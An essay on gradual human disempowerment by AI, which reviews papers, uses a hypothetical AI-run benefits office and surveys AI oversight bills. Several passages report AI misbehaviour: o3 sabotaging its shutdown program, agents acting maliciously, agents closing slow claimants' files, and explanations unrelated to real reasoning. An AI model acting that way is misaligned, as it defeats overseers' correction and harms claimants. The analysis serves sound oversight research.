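"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper, proposes that governments first measure the problem by tracking AI's share of the economy and of important decisions. To limit that share, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. Other proposals are meant to help people keep up, such as faster democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. The paper argues that making each system obey its owner would not be enough, so it also calls for research on keeping a whole society of people and AI systems in line with human interests.

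Kulveit and colleagues admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. Limiting what AI decides is the hardest part, because a country that insists on human decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. In an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), one member of the group calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI and says other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The token tax is a milder proposal, but its supporters want governments to pass it while those governments still need their citizens' support.

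### Would people still own everything?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes the best case against the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they earn wages, competition between endless copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax them heavily. AI may produce most films and songs, but people with money will still choose which ones to pay for.

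According to the notes, all this could leave a few people extremely rich and powerful, but those few would probably keep control if AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The notes estimate that everybody losing control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

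This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers little comfort to most people. The poorer half of American households own only about 1% of the country's shares. If their work lost its value, they would have little influence over the economy, whether that influence had passed to machines or to billionaires.

It probably wouldn't be bad to hand many decisions to aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. But somebody has to notice if the AI gets worse or starts to serve somebody else, and must still be able to do something about it.

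Finally, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the notes' suggestion that people could deal with a gradual problem as it appears. In its scenario, set around 2049, governments keep rushing to rescue industries that are visibly collapsing and neglect the slow erosion of people's role in the economy. The scenario is speculative, but cities adapted to the car in much the same way, by building roads that were each reasonable on their own.

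Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues is too passive. He accuses them of technological determinism and cites Winner's *Autonomous Technology* when he describes the view he rejects. He objects that every feedback loop in their scenario makes matters worse, whereas real people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. He expects AI to advance unevenly, with reversals and perhaps serious social conflict before the most powerful systems arrive.

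The campaigns against American data centres support Jedlička's view. But people's power to resist often depends on somebody needing them. American screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 because the studios still needed them.

### Early signs

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for a small-scale version of the problem by searching about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so customer satisfaction is a poor safeguard. The study also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, and their human members mostly go along with the AI, work could drift away from what people value even though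 a person still approves all of it.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence will start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It prematurely treats the power of social media algorithms to radicalise politics and swing elections as proven. Around the 2020 US election, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of many Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no detectable change in their political attitudes.

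### Winner's rules in a benefits office

Most of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose require government action. Winner's 1977 design rules are also useful to someone building or buying a single system. Under these rules, a technology should be easy to understand, change and live without. Winner worried about dependence because people who rely on systems they neither understand nor control are not free to change them. He also wanted the people who would live with a system to help plan, build and run it.

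Winner doubted that there was room for new designs among existing technologies. This is less of an obstacle with AI, because many of the institutions that will run on it have not been redesigned yet.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 200,000 claims a year. It used to employ 400 caseworkers, each of whom cost $80,000 and decided 500 claims a year. AI agents now decide 170,000 of the claims, and 60 caseworkers decide the 30,000 hardest. The office saves $27.2 million a year on staff, before paying for the AI.

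Much simpler software has done serious harm in this kind of work. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided by itself and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

| Winner's rule | What the office would do | How to measure it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
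| Non-experts can understand the system | Give claimants the real reasons for each decision in plain language | Ask 400 random claimants what would have changed the result, then rerun their claims to see whether they are right | Simpler criteria, which suit unusual cases less well |
| It is easy to change | Keep records that any supplier's AI can use, and have a second supplier ready | Days needed to apply a new rule correctly, or to switch suppliers | Running a second system on some of the claims |
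| It creates little dependence | Keep enough caseworkers to decide the most urgent claims by hand | Share of a week's claims that staff can decide without AI | $3.2 million a year |
| The people affected help to shape it | Let a board of claimants and caseworkers hold back new versions | How often the office changes something because of the board | Delays to improvements |

An AI can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached the decision, so a clear letter is not enough to meet the first rule. To test a letter that gives the claimant's savings as the reason for refusal, staff can remove the savings from the file and run the claim again. If the AI still refuses the claim, the letter was wrong or left something out.

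Changing the system should be fairly cheap. The office could send 4,000 claims a year, or 2%, to a second supplier's AI, so that it always has a replacement it knows works. It also needs either a contract that stops the main supplier from changing the model without permission or a downloadable model that it controls, because otherwise only the supplier will be able to change the system easily.

Reducing dependence costs much more. During a four-week failure, about 15,400 claims would arrive, and the 60 caseworkers could decide about 2,300. If a quarter of claimants have no other income, the office would need 100 caseworkers to decide their claims on time. The extra 40 would cost $3.2 million a year, which is about 12% of the staff savings, or $16 per claim. They could stay in practice by deciding 20,000 ordinary claims a year without seeing the AI's answers, and the office could then check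 the AI's answers against theirs.

When the board delays a new version, it can harm claimants in a way that would not appear in any budget. Suppose a new version would cut the share of claims that the AI wrongly refuses from 3% to 2%. With the extra caseworkers in place, the AI decides 150,000 claims a year, so a three-month delay would mean about 375 more wrongful refusals. The board might still be right to wait if it suspected a worse fault in the new version.

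Winner's rules can also conflict, and he did not explain which should come first. Claimants on the board might well prefer to spend the $3.2 million on higher benefits, and giving them more say would then make the office more dependent on AI.

### What past trials suggest

Nobody has tried the critics' remedies on an office like this one, so any advice from their history is an inference.

The record suggests that people should decide on limits before they depend on a system. The doctors at Stanford could easily give up their AI after three months because they still worked well without it. But governments can sometimes restrict a technology that people already depend on. By 1987, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world relied on CFCs, gases that were damaging the ozone layer. Governments still phased them out, which was easier because chemical companies could make substitutes.

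Deciding early has its own problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. The benefits office could reduce this problem by signing a two-year contract that lapses unless the office renews it, and by keeping most of its caseworkers during those two years.

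Keeping a working alternative also looks wise, though this too is an inference. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars but brought it back in 2015 because an enemy could disable GPS. It still had people who could teach the subject. But telephone companies closed their manual exchanges long ago, and callers have hardly missed them. An alternative is most worth paying for if a failure would hurt people quickly and rebuilding the old skills would take years, as it would in the benefits office.

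The history of citizens' panels suggests, again by inference, that public advice should come with a power to refuse. In 1998 the French panel on genetically modified maize could only ask for a moratorium. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration had the power to refuse approval for the sedative thalidomide, and she used it because she found the evidence inadequate. The United States avoided most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. Kelsey was an expert rather than a member of the public, but a citizens' board could hold the same kind of power. Panels without that power can still have influence, as when the Danish company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research after one. A veto can also protect the existing system, as when San Francisco's voters kept their waterfront freeway in 1986.

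Lastly, the record suggests that limits should be collective. The agreement on CFCs restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so they had little to gain by refusing to join. By contrast, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A pact to limit AI would need some way to detect cheating, or the most honest members would bear most of the burden.

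### Who can already refuse

Among public bodies in democracies, the European Commission has the clearest power to block an AI model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can mostly use this power only after a company has built the system.

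EU data protection law gives individuals a smaller power. They can generally contest important decisions made entirely by computer and have a person review them. This would help an applicant to the imaginary benefits office, as long as the office still employed someone who could judge the claim.

China's government can also block a public chatbot, because companies must register it with regulators before launch. Registration is partly meant to control the political content of chatbots' answers, so the power to block AI does not necessarily give the public more influence.

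In the United States, members of Congress have proposed several powers of this kind but have not passed them.

| Proposal (2026) | Main power over AI developers |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards |
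| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and officials could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the last three bills. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, because a company could use one to automate its own AI research long before selling it. Officials could also require a set level of human oversight, which in practice would let them ban fully automated AI research. The power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have grown 32-fold by then.

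In July, the original FRONTIER Act aimed to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, all three of the main bills left stronger state laws in place. Passing any of them may be harder. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law how the Trump administration already handles new models. A law would be harder for the next president to drop than the current informal arrangement.

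The Kill Switch Act illustrates why legal powers and working alternatives are needed together. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as concerning the technical ability to shut a system down. An office with 60 caseworkers might have that ability but not dare to use it, because thousands of people would go unpaid.

### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

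Cars replaced horses and took over streets, but people still wrote the traffic laws and attended the public meetings about them. AI can do the work of nearly everyone who once helped keep a technology in check.

Strikes give workers power because the employer loses production. If AI agents can run the benefits office, its caseworkers lose that power just when they have most reason to use it. Mumford anticipated this in general terms when he worried that automation would remove the people who might disobey.

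AI can also replace the experts that a citizens' panel depends on. The Danish panels could learn from disagreements among the specialists they questioned. If all the specialists prepare their answers with the same AI model, the panel may hear one view several times. The auditors who check an AI-run office will probably use AI as well, and may miss the same errors.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research on artificial delegates, AI systems that learn how people have voted on local budgets and then vote for those who are absent. With their votes included, the results came close to those of a full turnout. Such delegates could give more weight to people who are too busy or ill to vote. But a delegate trained on someone's old votes can't predict how that person would vote after questioning experts, as the Danish panels did. A government with a good simulation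 of its citizens may also see less reason to consult them.

An AI agent can take steps that nobody requested, unlike a car, which does nothing until someone starts it. If managers tell the agents in the benefits office to clear a backlog, the agents might close the files of claimants who are slow to reply. The test of an honest explanation would reveal this only if somebody thought to check the closed files.

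Switching off an agent may not be simple either. In 2025 tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged the program meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems it covered incapable of causing humanity to lose control, but that agents have since acted maliciously on their own. Winner's idea of disconnecting a system to study it assumes that the system will not interfere with the study.

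In other ways AI is easier to reverse than the car was. An office can return to last year's AI model the same day if it owns a copy or has a contract that guarantees access, whereas a city can't keep a spare set of streets designed for walkers.

### Could cheap expertise give people more influence?

Many people have little influence because they can't afford a lawyer, an economist or an engineer, and AI could give them similar help. In Britain, claimants win roughly two thirds of tribunal appeals over the main disability benefit, yet most people whose claims fail never appeal. A claimant with a free AI adviser could find the relevant rule, gather the evidence and write the appeal in an evening.

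Small shareholders in the United States vote only about 30% of their shares. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes giving them AI representatives that would vote according to their values and explain any surprising choice. The paper warns that people who delegate their votes may gradually stop understanding the issues, but investors who would not have voted anyway have less to lose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* more ambitiously suggests that governments could use AI to bring laws closer to what people want, instead of relying on representatives' guesses and occasional elections.

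The gains may shrink once everyone has such help. If appeals to the benefits office rise tenfold, the office will probably use AI to answer them, and the government may tighten the right to appeal. Delegating can also change how people behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* cites research in which people became more selfish and more willing to cheat when they acted through someone else.

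Cheap expertise is also only a partial solution to the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It helps people make a better case, but it doesn't give a company or government that no longer needs them a reason to listen. It helps most when an institution already has to listen, such as a benefits office whose decisions a tribunal can overrule. The Lucas stewards might have used AI to find out which of their 150 products would sell, which would have answered one of the main criticisms of their plan, but the company could still have refused to meet them.
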